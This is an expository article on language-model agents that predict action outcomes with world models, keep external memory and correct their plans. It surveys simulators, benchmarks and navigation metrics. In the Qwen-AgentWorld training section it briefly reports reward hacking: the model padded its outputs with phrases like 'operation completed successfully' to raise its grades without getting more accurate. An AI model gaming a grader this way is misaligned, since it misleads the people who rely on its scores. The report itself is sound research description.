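# Language-model agents that plan with a world model, remember, and correct their plans

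## What these agents are and what they navigate

A language-model agent is a program that runs a pretrained language model in a loop. On each turn, the model receives a description of the current situation, writes an action, and then receives a description of the result, which it uses to choose the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person after each reply, an agent continues until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Engineers use agents to operate websites, write and run code, play text games and plan simulated laboratory work, and some have begun to control robots with them. The language model is the agent's backbone, and is usually the same general-purpose model that powers a chatbot.

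Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 adds two things to this loop: a way to predict what an action will do before the agent takes it, and a record, kept outside the model, of what happened. With both, an agent can detect that a prediction failed and choose differently from then on, even after the failure has dropped out of the model's input.

### A mug in an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose an agent must put a clean mug on the shelf in a simulated kitchen it has never been in. Its first observation lists the furniture: a countertop, two cabinets, a fridge, a sink and a shelf. The agent writes "go to countertop" and reads that the countertop holds a loaf and a knife. It opens cabinet 1 and finds plates, then finds a mug in cabinet 2. It takes the mug, goes to the sink and writes "clean mug with sink", and the reply is "Nothing happens."

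The reply comes from ALFWorld, a real test environment that simulates a household in text and returns this reply whenever a command fails or changes nothing. In ALFWorld, a sink cleans a mug on command. Suppose this kitchen instead has a tap that the agent must turn on first. The agent now has evidence about this kitchen that its general knowledge of kitchens did not supply, and it may use that evidence well or badly. *ALFWorld* (2020), the paper by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues that introduced the environment, notes that an agent that always picks its top-ranked command tends to keep issuing the failed one, because the reply contains no useful feedback.

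### State, observation, policy and world model

Control theory and reinforcement learning have a standard description of this loop, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a version that suits agents which move between many environments. At step $t$ the kitchen is in some state $s_t$: where every object is, which doors stand open, whether the mug is clean. The agent never receives $s_t$. It receives an observation $o_t$, which covers the cabinet it has just opened and leaves out the one beside it. After the agent takes an action $a_t$, the state changes and a new observation follows:

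$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, e)$$

The tilde means "is a random draw from", and $e$ stands for the particular environment, such as one specific kitchen. Zhu assumes that $e$ stays the same throughout an episode, meaning one attempt at one task, and that the agent does not know it. Assuming a fixed environment is a simplification, since real websites change while people use them. The agent has only the task $g$ and its history $h_t$, the list of everything it has observed and done in the episode, ending with the latest observation.

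A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, written as a probability for each possible action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t, g)$$

Zhu's definition has only the history and the task. The extra term $m_t$ comes from *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026). The agent uses the current observation to search a store of records $\mathcal{M}$, and $m_t$ is what it finds and adds to the model's input. Unlike the history, which ends with the episode, $m_t$ can include information from earlier episodes, such as one in a kitchen last week.

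A world model runs in the other direction, from an action to its result. It is a distribution $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ over the next observation, given the history and a candidate action, where $\theta$ stands for whatever parameters the model has learned. Zhu writes out what an ideal one would compute. Where the possibilities can be listed, it is a sum over every present state $s$, next state $s'$ and environment $e$ that might be the real one:

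$$\sum_{e,\,s,\,s'} p(s, e \mid h_t, a_t)\; p(s' \mid s, a_t, e)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid s', e)$$

The first factor is what the agent can infer about the state and the environment from its history. The second is how the state changes, and the third is what the agent then observes. So a prediction can be uncertain because the agent does not know where things are, or because it does not know how this environment works. For example, if the history leaves a 70 percent chance that the mug is in cabinet 2, an accurate world model gives a 70 percent chance of seeing a mug when the agent opens that cabinet. Now suppose nine kitchens in ten have a sink that cleans on command. Before the attempt, the model should give the command a 90 percent chance of success. After "Nothing happens", it should give the same command a chance close to zero, provided nothing else could have made it fail, because this kitchen's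 sink almost certainly does not clean on command. The history is therefore useful even when an agent can see everything, because past results show how the environment behaves.

Keeping an agent's policy separate from its world model is useful when something goes wrong. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to synthesise a compound. The agent knows how to heat, purify and analyse samples, but its underlying language model predicts that the compound is stable up to 120 °C when it decomposes at 100 °C. An instruction to use a lower temperature next time would fix only the synthesis, while correcting the prediction would also fix decisions about how to ship and store the compound and which instrument can analyse it without destroying it.

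Separate jobs need not mean separate models. Zhu factors the joint probability of an action and its result as

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

and a language model can learn both factors from the same text. A transcript of an episode is a string in which observations and actions alternate. A model that continues the string after an observation is producing an action, and so acts as a policy. Let it continue after an action and it produces an observation, which makes it a world model. Zhu adds a caution that much later work bears out: a plausible continuation may be a wrong prediction, and ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

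The letter $s$ can mislead readers of the original papers. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses $s_t$ for the history of observations and actions, which it calls the interaction state, and not for the hidden condition of the environment.

### What stays fixed and what changes at work

Training sets the backbone's weights before the agent starts, and in many of these systems they stay frozen from then on. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent learns at work has to sit somewhere else. The nearest place is the model's input, which grows with every step and disappears when the episode ends. The external memory lasts longer. Wang and colleagues give each its own timescale: an estimate of the current situation, which their agent wipes after every episode, and a set of beliefs about how the environment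 responds, which persists. "The mug is in cabinet 2" belongs with the former, "the tap must be on" with the latter. (A related distinction, between stored events and the general rules an agent draws from them, matters most when an agent corrects its predictions.)

An agent can also update its weights while it works. Zhang and colleagues argue against doing so after every unexpected outcome, because updates to a large model take a lot of compute and can damage its existing knowledge, whereas a person can read and check a memory written in plain text. But Luo and colleagues cite research in which agents got worse as their memory grew without limit, because wrong entries led to errors in later decisions.

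A tool, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database, gives an agent more actions to choose from. Calling the tool is another action, and the tool's response is another observation. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts observations, the action may be a structured request for a file, with the file's contents as the observation.

An early experiment shows how a tool can prevent some errors and introduce others. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a frozen Google model, PaLM-540B, three commands for using Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. On a fact-checking test, this agent got 60.9 percent right, compared with 56.3 percent for the same model reasoning from memory alone. On questions that combine several facts, it did slightly worse, with 27.4 percent right compared with 29.4 percent.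 Yao and colleagues labelled 200 of those question-answering runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56 percent of the failures without Wikipedia and none with it. But 23 percent of the agent's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, and another 47 percent came from bad reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating earlier steps.

### Navigation in a wide sense

Navigation here means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. The states can be places, but on a website they are pages and half-completed forms, and in a series of experiments they include the condition of the samples and the settings of the apparatus.

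*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly still. It builds on earlier work by Chris Fields and Michael Levin, two of its authors, which defines a goal as a position in some problem space and competence as the ability to reach it from many starting points. Most of the paper's examples are biological. For instance, barium makes the heads of flatworms degenerate, but the worms then grow new heads that tolerate it. The paper treats this as cells moving through the space of possible gene activity until they reach a pattern that works.

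The paper adds remapping to navigation, which means updating the internal representation of the problem as new information comes in. A short passage applies both ideas to language-model agents. The prompt that sets the task becomes an internal representation, a pattern of numbers inside the model. The agent compares that representation with the experimental results, retrieved knowledge and tool output that have accumulated outside it. New information changes the representation, and the agent navigates the changed space by acting to reduce the remaining error. In the kitchen example, "Nothing happens" enters the model's input, the representation of the sink changes from something that cleans to something that needs a step first, and the agent looks for the tap.

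The proposal is conceptual. Hartl and colleagues argue by analogy between cells, image generators and language models, and they report no experiment on agents. Their description would fit almost any agent that reads a result before acting again, including one that never makes an explicit prediction. They also use "error" loosely, sometimes for the distance from the goal and sometimes for the gap between a prediction and what the system then perceives. An agent can reduce one without reducing the other. It might find a clean mug in the fridge by chance while its prediction about the sink stays wrong, or learn exactly how the tap works and never finish the chore. Still, the outline fairly describes what an agent would have to do. Experiments on working agents are needed to show which mechanisms do it, and how well.

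### Where the ideas came from, and what "world model" means

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, which let them try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces this idea from Craik to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1990 reinforcement-learning design, in which a program acted, learned a model from the results and planned with that model in a single loop. Jürgen Schmidhuber was pairing controllers with predictive networks at about the same time. Ha and Schmidhuber brought the pairing into modern deep learning in *World Models* (2018). For a car-racing game, they trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the action. A controller with only 867 parameters steered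 the car. It averaged 632 points using the compressed frames alone and 906 when it also used the predictor's internal state, above the 900 needed to solve the game. In a second game, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation of the game and then moved it to the real one.

Language models entered this history separately. ReAct, the 2022 work with the Wikipedia commands, let the model write short "thoughts" between actions, which add to the model's input without changing the environment. On ALFWorld, with one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. The reason for that success is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and reports that changes as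 slight as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. Reflexion and Generative Agents followed in 2023. In Reflexion, an agent writes a critique of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. In Generative Agents, simulated characters retrieve memories partly by age and importance. None of the three has a separate world model, but they contributed the loop and the memory. ReAct is now used mainly as a baseline for newer agents.

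"World model" now has several meanings. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) lists renderers, which output images; simulators, which output the state of a scene; and planners, which output actions. The Shanghai paper separates models that mainly help an agent understand the present situation from models that mainly predict the next one. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) proposes widening the idea to "world proxies", which include memory lookups, stored skills and checks on a plan, because each gives an agent information without a resource-intensive real action. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers may report strong progress under one meaning and be impossible to compare under another.

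For agents, a world model is anything that predicts what the agent will observe next if it takes a given action, which is close to a broad reading of Zhu's distribution. A frozen language model prompted to guess the result of a click qualifies, as does a list of rules that yields a prediction, though the kinds differ a good deal in accuracy and in the compute they need. A video generator that takes no action as input does not qualify, and neither does a memory lookup that only returns related notes.

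### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Two text environments recur in this research. ALFWorld turns household chores from a 3D simulator into text. It has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and a standard test set of 134 tasks in rooms that are not in the training set. One "go to" or "clean" command stands for many robot movements, so the text version tests searching and ordering steps but not steering or grasping. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates simplified heat, electricity, chemistry and plant growth across ten connected locations, and sets 30 tasks from elementary-school science. In one, the agent must find a metal fork, wire it into a circuit with a light bulb, and put it in a blue or a green box depending on whether it conducts.

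Both are more predictable than the kitchen with the awkward tap. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the only uncertainty in either is where the relevant objects are. Sinks clean and stoves heat much as a language model's training would suggest. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can search and put steps in order, but weak evidence that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar place. Scores also vary with the set-up. In the EvoBelief experiments, a ReAct agent without added memory completed 46 percent of ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.4 as its backbone and 34 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. On ScienceWorld, Haiku did better, with 56 percent against 41 percent for GPT-5.4.

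## Choosing a world model

An agent can use the predictions its backbone model already makes, with nothing extra to build, or its builders can copy the environment so that every "prediction" is a real result. The options in between are a language model prompted to act as a simulator, one trained on recorded interactions, a set of rules or a program, a small network that learns how states change, and a model that predicts video or compressed images. Building more does not always help. In October 2026, a prompted model with notes from 20 recorded sessions predicted terminal output better than a model trained on millions of recordings.

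### Scoring a prediction

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored language models as simulators of five text environments in an experiment called Word2World. The environments were ALFWorld; ScienceWorld; TextWorld, which generates text adventures; WebShop, a simulated shopping site; and StableToolBench, which covers more than 10,000 software tools. In each test, the model received a real history and the next action, and had to predict the next observation and whether the task was now complete. An answer counted as correct only if both predictions matched the record exactly. This score is a lower bound on accuracy, because a prediction that describes the right state in different words is marked wrong.

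For StableToolBench, whose tools return free-form output, Li and colleagues added word-level F1. If $P$ is the share of predicted words that occur in the real observation, and $R$ the share of real words that occur in the prediction, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Their trained model scored 49 percent on exact match there and 79 percent on F1. F1 is more forgiving, but it can be high even when a prediction gets a crucial detail wrong. If a simulator predicts "the mug is in cabinet 2" when the mug is in cabinet 3, five of the six words match, so F1 is 0.83, but the agent goes to the wrong cabinet. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, could also stay high when a prediction named the wrong item or invented a tool's output.

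Comparing facts avoids both problems. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks each predicted change in a simulated software tool against a label that a program supplies. This requires a program that can read the environment's state. Without one, a second language model can grade the prediction against the real observation.

None of these scores measures whether a whole simulated episode would work in reality, so Li and colleagues also had an agent attempt tasks in both the real environment and the simulator, then ran its simulator actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. With a trained simulator of ALFWorld, a GPT-4o agent completed 58 percent of the tasks in the real environment and its replayed actions completed 57 percent, a ratio of 0.99. In WebShop the figures were 29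 and 17 percent, a ratio of 0.56.

### Expectations and prompted simulators

An agent without a separate world model still acts on expectations about what its actions will do. It bases them on the same history it uses to choose actions, and may write them down in its reasoning before it acts. These expectations need no data beyond the backbone's training and add almost no computation to each step. *Qwen-AgentWorld* measured their accuracy for an agent with 35 billion parameters on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. On the turns where the agent wrote down an expectation, 69.9 percent agreed with what happened. Expectations on the other turns could not be checked. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. The agent expected the server to choose a delivery route before checking that the recipient existed, but the server checks first. The agent kept adjusting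 delivery settings until time ran out.

The builder can give a language model a description of the environment, the history and a candidate action, and instruct it to write the next observation, which makes the prediction explicit and checkable. Worked examples help up to a point. With three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's exact-match score on ScienceWorld rose from 57 to 73 percent, but GPT-4o's scores levelled off after ten to twenty. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that each prediction of a terminal screen by GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.04 and took about 26 seconds. At that rate, an agent that compared five commands before every step would spend about $0.20 per step, and more than two minutes if it made the calls one after another.

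Prompted predictions tend to be well formatted but factually wrong. On web pages, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 out of 100 for format and 37.6 for factual accuracy. Such errors can make a whole episode fail. In ALFWorld, an agent completed 97 percent of its tasks inside a prompted simulator, but only 3 percent when Long and colleagues replayed its actions in the real game. The same agent normally completes 93 percent when it acts in the real game directly. In one episode, the agent tried to place a tissue box with a "put" command that ALFWorld does not accept. The real game would have changed nothing, but the simulator reported success, and its later observations stayed consistent with that false report.

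Trace2Env leaves the model frozen and gives it a reference text compiled from 20 recorded sessions for the terminal and 40 successful episodes for ALFWorld. The text contains action formats, general rules and the original observations. A separate record tracks what has changed in the current episode, and a program rejects proposed changes that break the known constraints. With these additions, the ALFWorld agent completed 88 percent of tasks inside the simulator and 85 percent on replay. Terminal predictions became slower and more expensive, at about 38 seconds and $0.19 each. Adding the original observations to a bare list of formats raised the terminal accuracy score by 2.5 points, while adding only the general rules lowered it by 1.1, with a standard error of 0.9.

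A simulator can predict only the parts of an observation that change. A web page can be thousands of tokens long, while a click changes only a few elements. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several web simulators that work this way. Their output is shorter, but in one experiment the survey cites, predicted changes lost accuracy faster than predicted full pages as plans grew longer.

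### Training a language model on recordings

In *Word2World*, training improved accuracy much more than prompting did. The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write the observations in recorded episodes, using 40,000 GPT-4o episodes for each of the three text games. The model reached 99.9 percent exact match on ALFWorld and 98.6 percent on ScienceWorld, compared with 77 and 73 percent for the best prompted model. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 episodes in all three games, but it kept improving up to about 70,000 on WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples on StableToolBench. A trained simulator can also be cheap to run. *EnvSimBench* cut costs by more than 90 percent by adding a specialised model with 4 billion parameters to a pipeline that builds practice environments for agents.

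The simulator had a large advantage in reaching its near-perfect scores. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it received the environment's starting configuration, which can include things an agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have this information, so its simulator would predict less well. It also matters which agents produced the training episodes. In ScienceWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that makes different mistakes. Training on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81.

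### Qwen-AgentWorld

Alibaba's Qwen team applied the same idea on a much larger scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, built from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains. These are web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing, desktop computers, and tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface. The models receive and output screens as text that lists the elements on them.

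Training had three stages. During continued pre-training, the model learned to write the environment's response at every turn. It also trained on texts about law, medicine and other fields, since simulating a hospital's records system requires some medical knowledge. Many responses, such as a tool repeating its input, carry little information, so the team kept those turns as context but trained on only 5 percent of their tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then used 7,094 examples with long reasoning before the prediction. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each example, and the team kept the best if it passed a quality threshold.

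The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 92,308 recordings. Nine-tenths of the reward came from a language model that graded each prediction, and one-tenth came from programs that checked it. The model being trained began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its output, which raised its grades without making its predictions more accurate. The checking programs and a requirement that fixed content match exactly limited how much reward it could gain this way.

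To score the result, the team built AgentWorldBench, with 2,170 test cases from real sessions in which five strong models attempted nine existing benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and gives one to five points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and quality, meaning completeness without padding. The average is then rescaled to a score out of 100. The prediction must exactly reproduce a file that the agent has already read, but the version number of preinstalled software only has to be plausible. Three candidate graders differed in strictness but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

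The larger model averaged 58.7, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.8, which were only prompted, but a lead of about half a point means little. The training made a clearer difference, raising the larger model from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller from 47.7 to 56.4. Web search was the hardest domain for every model, with a best score of 37.8, because no history contains the current state of the web. Newer models soon did better on the terminal cases, where the trained model scored 57.7. Long and colleagues got 60.7 by prompting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 65.4 from Trace2Env with GPT-5.6 Sol. Predictions also take a lot of computation, because the average input ranges from 12,900 tokens for a terminal case to 59,300 for one using the tool protocol, and the model reasons at length before it answers.

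The first use was as a practice environment for other agents. From a small pool of real sessions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, the team generated 4,000 simulated environments. Training in them raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, a test of similar work. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, was the simulator instead, the agent scored 47.8, no better than without the practice.

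The value of practice also depended on the information the simulator received. On Tool Decathlon, a test spanning 32 software applications, practice in plain simulation lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state and instructions to introduce difficulties, such as errors and partial results. For search, the team had the model simulate invented worlds, where an agent cannot answer from memory. An agent trained this way scored 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the web, compared with 45.6 for one trained on a live search engine. Part of that advantage probably arose because the simulated search results left out details, so the agent learned to open full pages.

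The other use was as a warm-up, in which the team trained the 35-billion-parameter agent itself to predict observations, with no practice at acting. Its scores then rose on all seven agent benchmarks tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the score went from 33.3 to 39.6, and the share of correct written expectations from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. The team compared the agent with the same model before the extra training, so the results don't show whether the gains came from practising prediction or from further reinforcement learning in general.

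### Rules and program code

A program can also serve as the world model. It computes the next state from a structured state and an action, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A person can write the rules, or a language model can write them from recordings or a description. *PatchWorld* (2026) fitted programs to seven environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. The finished programs make no calls to a language model, so each prediction takes very little compute. Five steps into a rollout, the best version had an F1 score of 0.58, compared with 0.59 for a language model prompted directly.

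Rules are also easy to read and correct. If the kitchen program lacks the condition that the tap must be on, adding one line fixes every later prediction about the sink. But complete rules are hard to get. *Text2World* (2025) found that language models wrote better formal rules from concrete descriptions, which state what each action does, than from general ones, which leave the model to infer it. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has only general descriptions. And no practical set of rules covers a search engine, because its results depend on what others have published.

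### A small transition model, and HYBRID-WM

A small neural network can learn from examples how states change. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) trained networks far smaller than any language model, with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Each network takes one possible action and a graph of tasks marked pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. It predicts the next graph and estimates whether the action is valid, how risky it is and how much it helps. The training data came from 500 tasks in each environment and included the true result of every action. These networks run in a fraction of the time a language model needs, but they work only with a fixed format of states and actions and cannot interpret a goal in ordinary language.

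Song and Cai's system, HYBRID-WM, uses the network to catch a language model's false predictions before they affect later steps. In their example, an agent issues a command to open a door and predicts that the door is now open, when it is still shut. If the agent does not check, the false prediction stays in its input. The agent tries to walk through, fails, and may then make another wrong choice because it still plans as if the door were open.

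At each step of HYBRID-WM, the network first predicts the result of every available action. The system then compiles a short list, which Song and Cai call the planning skeleton, of the actions with the highest predicted value and those with the highest predicted risk. An entry might say that running task 3 is 91 percent likely to be valid, carries a risk of 0.14 and would complete task 3. The language model reads the skeleton with the goal and the current state, then picks an action and writes down the state it expects. The system compares the two predictions. If $A$ is the set of tasks whose status the language model expects to change, and $B$ the set that the network expects to change, their agreement is

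$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the language model predicts that running task 3 will complete both task 3 and task 7, while the network predicts that only task 3 will change, because task 7 still depends on unfinished work. They agree on one of the two tasks, so the agreement score is 0.5. High agreement allows the action, and moderate agreement raises its estimated risk. When agreement is low, the language model receives a description of the discrepancy and a request to revise its answer, which it may keep if it can justify it from the current state. A separate check suggests safer alternatives to high-risk actions. The score compares only which tasks change, not what they change to, so if one model predicts that a task will complete and the other predicts that it will fail, this counts as full agreement.

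Song and Cai also work out how much such a check can help. If it detects a wrong prediction with probability $\alpha$, and then corrects it with probability $\beta$, the chance of a wrong prediction falls by the factor

$$1 - \alpha\beta$$

With both at 0.9, about a fifth of the errors remain. This holds if the check never makes a correct prediction wrong, which an inaccurate network could do.

Song and Cai tested HYBRID-WM on four kinds of planning problem. In TaskGraph, the agent completes workflows whose steps depend on one another. In ToolChain, it calls tools that need each other's outputs. In ResourceAlloc, jobs compete for limited resources, and in RepairFlow, faults spread between components. HYBRID-WM completed 83.8 percent of tasks, compared with 66.8 percent for a language agent that replans at every step and at most 62.5 percent for planning with the network alone. These runs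 used a program that imitates a language model instead of a real one. The program chose actions and made errors at rates that Song and Cai set from five GPT-4o-mini episodes of TaskGraph and then adjusted for the other three problems.

In runs with the real GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed every task on all four problems with or without the network, so the tests could not show any gain in success. With the network, the share of task statuses the agent predicted wrongly fell from 17.6 to 3.5 percent, while token use rose by about 20 percent. Part of that fall may come from copying, because the skeleton shows the language model the network's answer before the model writes its own. On a different problem, which involved following links through a knowledge graph, the success rate in live runs rose from 83.3 to 87.2 percent, while token use rose by about 75 percent. This evidence supports using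 a small network to check predicted states when a program can read the state and true results are available for training. The evidence that this helps agents complete more tasks is much weaker.

### Video, compressed images and exact copies

Robots need predictions about what a camera will show. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that predicts which video frames will follow a sequence of robot actions. The model learns from recorded robot sessions and must generate every frame in full, including background that does not affect the task. A latent-space model avoids this by predicting a compressed version of the image, as in the car-racing game. People cannot read the compressed version, so they have to check it by turning it back into a picture or testing how well an agent performs with it.

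In both kinds, objects can drift away from where they should be. *Rollback* (2026) compared a video model's predictions with real recordings of a robot playing tabletop curling. The colour error in the last quarter of a sequence was 1.90 times that in the first quarter. In one sequence, a stone that had stopped at the centre of the target moved to its edge in the prediction. Updating the model on new recordings reduced the ratio to 1.38. Bardhan and colleagues trained their model on sequences it had generated, so that it learned to continue from its own mistakes. Its predictions were closer to the real video than those of the strongest earlier model in 98 percent of paired comparisons.

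An exact copy of the environment, such as a duplicate of a website with its own database, takes in the real action and returns the real result. An agent can try a purchase or delete a file in the copy without real consequences, and each trial requires only the time to run it and reset the copy. A copy is hard to get because it requires the original's code, data and infrastructure. Long and colleagues did not have the original Android and software environments behind AgentWorldBench, and compiled their reference books from the benchmark's recordings. A copy also goes out of date when the original changes.

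### Longer rollouts

Most of the scores above are for predicting one step from a real history. In a rollout the model reads its own predictions, so an error at step two becomes part of the input at step three. If each step were independently right with probability $p$, all $n$ steps of a rollout would be right with probability $p^n$. For ten steps in ALFWorld, that gives 99 percent for the trained Qwen2.5-7B and 7 percent for the best prompted model. Real errors are not independent. Some do no harm, while others, like the misplaced tissue box, spoil the rest of the rollout. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) cites a reinforcement learning bound on the gap between an agent's simulated and real reward, which is proportional to both the length of the rollout and the error per step.

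How fast the score falls depends on the environment. In *PatchWorld*, the prompted model's F1, averaged over the seven environments, fell only from 0.64 to 0.59 over five steps. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. After five steps, most models almost never predicted the exact position, and errors grew especially when the models had to guess the other players' orders. Fine-tuning reduced this error growth. Word2World's trained Qwen simulator had average consistency ratios of 0.91 to 0.96 in the three text games and 0.67 in WebShop, where it had to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the rollout from real search results, the GPT-4o agent's ratio in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent can often start from real results too, by carrying out a harmless action, such as a search,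 and predicting only what follows.

Longer rollouts can still be useful for training. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robot controllers inside a latent-space model and found that longer imagined sequences gave better controllers within the range tested. This may be because the controller earned a reward only on success, which a longer sequence is more likely to reach.

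### The options compared

| Option | Best use | Main weakness | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's own expectations | Familiar environments where mistakes are easy to undo | Often unwritten, so errors pass unnoticed | Have the agent write its expectation before acting, then compare it with the result |
| Prompted simulator | Trying out a few steps when recordings are scarce | Right form, wrong facts | Replay its action sequences in the real environment |
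| Trained language model | Many predictions in a well-recorded domain; practice for other agents | Needs thousands of recordings and does worse with unfamiliar agents | Exact match or graded facts on unseen episodes, then replay with an agent that supplied no training data |
| Rules or program code | Stable environments whose state a program can read | Wrong wherever the rules leave something out | Run it on recorded transitions and read the rules that fail |
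| Small transition model | Checking a language model's predicted changes at each step | Fixed format of states and actions; cannot interpret a goal in words | Accuracy on unseen transitions, then live runs with and without it |
| Video or latent-space model | Robots and other tasks that depend on images | Objects drift as the rollout lengthens | Compare with real recordings over the full length the agent will use |
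| Exact copy | Actions that are costly or impossible to undo | Often unobtainable; goes out of date | Run the same harmless actions in the copy and the original at intervals |

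## Keeping track of the place and the task

All of these world models predict from a history that gets longer with every step. Suppose someone tells a robot to turn right, pass the kitchen and stop near the sofa, in a home it has never entered. Within a few minutes it has dozens of camera images, most of them showing walls and floor. To choose its next move, it needs to know where it has already been and how much of the instruction it has carried out. Otherwise it may circle between the same two rooms, or walk past the sofa while still looking for a kitchen it has already passed.

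The record that prevents this has to last for only one episode, unlike lessons kept for later tasks.

### R2R-CE and its scores

Most of the evidence comes from R2R-CE, short for Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments. In the original Room-to-Room task, an agent jumped between fixed points in 3D scans of real buildings. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) removed the fixed points, so the agent moves through the same scans in small steps, usually 25 cm forward. The dataset has 5,611 paths, according to *NavMorph* (2025), with about three English instructions for each. The average path is 9.89 metres long and the average instruction has 32 words. Agents are usually compared on 1,839 episodes in buildings absent from the training data, or on a sample of 100 of them because each episode can take many calls to a large model.

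An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, and the success rate is the share of episodes that do. It ignores how far the agent wandered on the way. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent succeeds after walking 16, the episode scores 10/16, or 0.625. A failed episode scores 0, even if the agent stopped 3.1 metres from the goal. The 2018 paper predicted that 0.5 would be a good score in complex buildings that the agent had not seen before.

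*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, and that it penalises the same detour more on a short route than on a long one. A 2-metre detour lowers the score to 0.71 on a 5-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre one, so scores from datasets with different path lengths are not comparable.

A third measure, the oracle success rate, is the share of episodes in which the agent came within 3 metres of the goal at any time, whether or not it stopped there. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) attributes a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success to the agent having trouble knowing when to stop.

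In the smaller sample of 100 episodes, an agent whose true success rate is 50 percent will often score from 45 to 55 percent by chance. Except where noted, the agents below use frozen general-purpose models with no training in navigation. The best models trained for the task complete up to about 70 percent of R2R-CE episodes.

### Full and compressed histories

The simplest record is the whole history. A program adds every image and action to the model's input, and the model has to pick out what matters. *HAM-VLN* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the route. With every past panorama in the input, the model received 57,700 tokens per decision and the agent completed 53.3 percent of 100 episodes. With only the last three stops, it completed 58.0 percent and used about half as many tokens per episode (375,500 instead of 746,100). The full history did not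 help and may have done harm, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlapping images unrelated to the current part of the instruction.

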